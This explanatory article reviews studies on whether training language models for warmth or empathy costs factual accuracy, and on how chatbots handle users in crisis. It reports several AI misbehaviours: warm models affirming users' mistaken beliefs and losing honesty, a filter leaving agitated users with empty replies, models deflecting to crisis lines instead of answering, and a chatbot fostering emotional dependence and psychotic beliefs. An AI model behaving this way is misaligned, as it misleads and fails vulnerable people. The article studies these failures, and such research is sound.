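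The models answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and responded to 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm models' error rates were on average 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals', depending on the test. The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the experiment (2026), most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call the idea "an interesting response".

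The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness widened the gap by about 60%, while anger and happiness did not significantly change it.

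The evidence on sycophancy is in the row for wrong beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues say that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's mistake. Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a wrong belief, but they already made about 7 points more when nobody had stated a belief, so only about 4 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user. Sycophancy in this narrow sense also can't explain the result for sadness, because those messages didn't contain a mistake.

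### Checking that warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested broad knowledge with MMLU and maths with GSM8K. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the warm models' extra errors.

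Length didn't explain most of the gap either. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on these. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. Comparing warm models directly with cold ones could exaggerate the harm from warmth, though, because training a model to be direct may itself improve accuracy.

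Instructing Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to be warm, without any training, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not on every test.

### Training without a change of tone

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* argues that the blame lies mainly with ShareGPT, whose long, varied chats look nothing like test questions. Its researchers built a version of the dataset about ten times as large, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of three variants:

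- *no-tone*, with ChatGPT's original replies
- *warm*, with replies rewritten as if by the user's closest and most supportive friend
- *adaptive*, with a direct tone for facts, a firm one for correcting mistakes, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support

The table averages the published scores of the three models. MASK tests honesty by pressuring a model to write something false, such as an article claiming to prove that the moon landings were a hoax, and checking whether the text contradicts the answers the model gives without that pressure.

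| Test | Original | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy of counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

The warm models scored more than a point higher on empathy than the no-tone models, which were trained without warmth, but the two groups were equally accurate on facts. The no-tone models also lost accuracy, which suggests that warmth did not cause the losses.

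This seems to contradict the cold control, but the second experiment used smaller models, about five times as much training material in total and twice the learning rate, so its fine-tuning could have done more general damage. Llama-8B is the only model in both experiments, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. On the three factual tests, its no-tone version lost 4.3 points on average and its warm version lost 6.0, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for most of the warm version's loss.

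The format of the questions may matter even more. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. Their warm models mostly kept their scores on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. A model that has to pick A or B can't soften a correction so much that it no longer corrects the error, so the multiple-choice versions could miss this problem.

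In both comparisons, ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies but a model rewrote the warm ones, and the rewriting could have made them better or worse in ways other than tone. It would be fairer to have the same model paraphrase every reply without changing its tone.

### Choosing better training examples

The rebuttal also reports an attempt to avoid the damage. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to 4,803 prompts from sources closer to the tests, such as maths problems, medical questions and requests for mental health advice. One set was warm, and the other had a tone suited to each topic.

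The warm models' factual accuracy now stayed within 3 points of the originals' on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But on the counselling test, two of them gained only 0.14 and 0.09 points for empathy, and the third lost 0.39. Because empathy barely rose, we can't conclude from this experiment that raising it leaves accuracy intact.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* attributes the odd empathy results partly to the counselling test, which covers only 100 distinct questions. The researchers therefore trained their own empathy evaluators on about 45,000 texts. These evaluators and two model judges scored the warm version of each model higher than both the original and the adaptive version in 17 of 18 comparisons.

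To validate the evaluators, the researchers had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic answer to each question, with similar facts and length, and GPT-4o-mini write a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each answer. The evaluators then picked the more empathetic answer from each pair. The best new evaluator matched the human ratings 78% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. SocioT, the warmth score from the earlier experiment, matched them only 31% of the time. This is a good reason not to treat SocioT as a measure of empathy, though people did find the earlier warm models warmer.

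The 78% includes the easy pairs with a short neutral answer, on which some judges were almost perfect. If an evaluator got all of those right and they made up half the total, its accuracy on the subtle pairs would be only 56%, barely better than guessing. So the evidence that these warm models became more empathetic is not very strong.

Honesty did get worse in the warm models, whose MASK scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions, trained on the same prompts, scored 42%, 51% and 62%. This is evidence against the paper's own thesis, because only the training answers differed. Perhaps the adaptive models gained more from practice at firm correction than the warm ones lost from warmth. MASK scores also change a lot for unclear reasons. Qwen's, for example, had doubled after no-tone training on ShareGPT.

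A small reinforcement learning experiment found a similar pattern. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a reward centred on empathy raised its counselling score from 3.59 to 3.92, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. The experiment was a single run and had no comparison model trained on a different reward.

### The same empathy at different prices

Instructions alone can also raise empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested eight sets of instructions on two models. Among them, "extreme empathy" told the model to make emotional connection its highest priority, "closest friend" reused the earlier study's wording, and "accuracy first" allowed warmth only where it didn't compromise the facts.

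| Model | Instructions | Empathy (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | 3.67 | 82.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Extreme empathy | 4.73 | 81.1% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closest friend | 4.34 | 80.9% | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy first | 3.79 | 85.3% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Llama-8B | Minimal | 3.47 | 74.3% | 66.4% | 55.0% |
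| Llama-8B | Extreme empathy | 4.69 | 67.7% | 70.2% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B | Closest friend | 4.67 | 57.9% | 69.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama-8B | Accuracy first | 3.78 | 79.9% | 68.0% | 58.6% |

With Llama-8B, two sets of instructions produced almost the same empathy score, but one lowered accuracy by about 10 points more than the other on TruthfulQA and 9 more on MedQA. On GPT-4o-mini, extreme empathy raised the empathy score by more than a point and lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on each factual test, though by 5 points at maths. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how someone asks for empathy, and telling a chatbot to behave like a best friend seems to cause a large loss. TriviaQA requires an exact match with the reference answer, so some of GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop on TriviaQA may come from chatty wording rather than wrong facts.

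### How much of the trade-off remains?

The claim that empathy necessarily makes a model get facts wrong seems too strong. Ordinary fine-tuning can do similar damage, and some ways of raising empathy do very little. But the cold control is good evidence that warmth training reduced accuracy in three larger models, and nobody has repeated that experiment with a no-tone version of those models.

The finding about users' mistaken beliefs has also held up better than the finding about factual errors in general, mainly because the rebuttal hardly tests it. Its sycophancy questions cover matters of opinion, such as philosophy and politics, and the three original models already chose the user's side about 94% to 96% of the time, so sycophancy had almost no room to increase. None of the questions combined a sad user with a false factual belief, which would be similar to the tenant's question about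 rent.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* introduces EMOFACT, a test that adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 factual questions, giving 13,312 variants. The warm models did not clearly lose more accuracy than the originals when the user was emotional. However, these results are averages over the four emotions, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found a significantly wider gap only for sadness.

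EMOFACT also found that emotional wording cut the original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering the question. An upset mother asking about her daughter's medicine needs an answer as well as concern.

All the models in this dispute are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may combine warmth and accuracy better, particularly if their developers train them to disagree kindly. The rebuttal's adaptive training included examples of firm correction. When users were emotional, Llama scored 64% on honesty after this training, compared with 38% for its warm version.

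### Steering one part of empathy moves the others

Empathy itself has parts, and raising one can lower another. Ha and colleagues tested this by changing a model's internal activity as it writes, a method called activation steering. For each of EPITOME's three components, they took 100 replies that showed the component and 100 that didn't, and recorded the model's activity at the end of each reply. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they added back while the model wrote a new reply:

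new activity = old activity + α × (average with the component − average without it)

A positive α should produce more of the component and a negative one less. At layer 15, around the middle of the tested models, this worked for all three components according to the EPITOME classifiers. But pushing a model to explore, which means asking the person more about the situation, also lowered its scores on the other two components.

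| Change when steering towards explorations (α = 1) | Explorations | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.57 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

In Mistral, the method changed interpretations more than it changed the behavior it targeted. Using it to make the tenant's chatbot ask more questions might also make the chatbot say less about why the landlord's laugh hurt.

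The way the models represent these components may be part of the reason. The directions for explorations and interpretations are partly opposed, with cosines between −.45 and −.53. The directions for explorations and emotional reactions are almost unrelated, so the loss of sympathy needs another explanation. Ha and colleagues suggest that a question may take the place of a sympathetic sentence.

Only automatic scorers rated the steered replies, and their results didn't fully agree. Steering towards interpretations raised the classifier's score by 0.16 to 0.35 but changed GPT-5-mini's by less than 0.1. GPT-5-mini's scores were already near the maximum before steering, so they had little room to rise.

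The study also suggests that findings about one way of raising empathy may not apply to another. Telling Llama to be a "cynical person" lowered its emotional reactions by 0.55, far more than steering at α = −1 did. Yet across all the personas and models tested, the three steering directions accounted for only about 3% of the internal change the personas caused (measured by squared size). Instructions and steering can move the same score while changing mostly different things inside the model, so their side effects on accuracy, which Ha and colleagues didn't measure, could also differ.

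*From Encoding to Generation* found that traces of anger fade between a user's message and a small Llama model's reply, but it only observed the model's activity, so it can't show what causes the fading.

### Did newer ChatGPT models lose their empathy?

When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and attachment to a chatbot. They ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models and had an automated judge score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

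| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models, but crisis detection improved and advice safety fell. The gain and loss partly cancel out in the overall score, which weights crisis detection at 30% and advice safety at 20%, and the remaining difference isn't significant.

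The changes are larger in individual scripts. In one where a minor gradually discloses self-harm, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for crisis detection early in the disclosure, while the newer GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that, under the rubric, should be left to professionals.

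These results don't show that the protesters were wrong. Nearly all the empathy scores were close to the maximum, so the scale may not have measured what users missed. Every model had instructions to "be warm", which could have removed a difference in their usual manner. The study also used OpenAI's developer interface and compared the full-sized GPT-4o with two small models, whereas many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with other models in the ChatGPT app. The protesters might also have been missing a familiar personality, which a score for a scripted conversation with a stranger wouldn't capture.

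Independent tests also found improvement in crisis detection. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as requests for fiction or role-play about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar results from the company Mpathic, which had clinicians design 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns. The leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

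### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A compassionate reply can say nothing harmful and still leave someone without help. Suppose the tenant's messages become so hopeless that she may be in danger. The reply "That sounds unbearable, and I'm so sorry you're carrying it alone" would score well on many empathy scales. A crisis counsellor would probably also ask whether she was safe, suggest something to get her through the next hour and tell her whom to call.

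*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured these things separately. The test, from the AI data company Scale AI, has 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many of their own. Three model judges decided which items each reply met, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earned. Each of the 25 models tested ran three times, a sensible precaution because crisis scores varied so much between runs in *EMPATH*.

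| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offering suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The median model did much better at compassion than at de-escalation, so a score for warmth would have missed one of the largest weaknesses. *DistressBench* compares finished models, so this result doesn't show that compassion makes models worse at de-escalation. Running it on Ibrahim and colleagues' original, warm and cold models would test this more directly.

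The best-known figure from *DistressBench* is that when models met every item for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one item about resources 35.3% of the time. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, drew on this figure to report that chatbots spot distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The figure is easy to misread because a reply that gave a general crisis line but left out a more suitable service would count as a miss.

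Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases. In 94.5% of them, the model had offered some route to human help, though sometimes only earlier in the conversation, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or an emergency service. In the other 5.5%, it had offered no route. Multiplying that rate by the 35% suggests that models never pointed to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised a crisis. That is far below 35%, but still serious when so many people use chatbots.

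Some of the missed items may also be matters of judgement. When the researchers showed models their own reply beside one that met a missed item, the models usually chose their own. For items about resources, the models' answers explicitly defended the omission 39% of the time. *DistressBench* doesn't establish whether the clinicians or the models were right. The item about not being a clinician appears in nearly every list partly because the model that drafted the lists always included it.

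Length also affects the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, but its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words.

The judging seems reasonably sound, even though one of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, came last as a chatbot, largely because it often failed to recognise a crisis. The panel agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other, and a panel of three different judges produced almost the same ranking and a similar figure for missed resources, 37.3%.

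Refusing to answer isn't a safe substitute for this kind of help. One model returned no text in 7.5% of the conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted every empty response as a success.

Most of the scored conversations have three user messages or fewer, so they can't show what happens when someone returns to the same subject for hours. Rein and colleagues therefore asked trained testers to hold 20 longer conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each about 40 exchanges long. The testers tried to provoke failures and recorded at least one failure in 18 of the 20 conversations. Sycophancy was the most common, occurring in 15 conversations, while encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychotic beliefs each occurred in 10.
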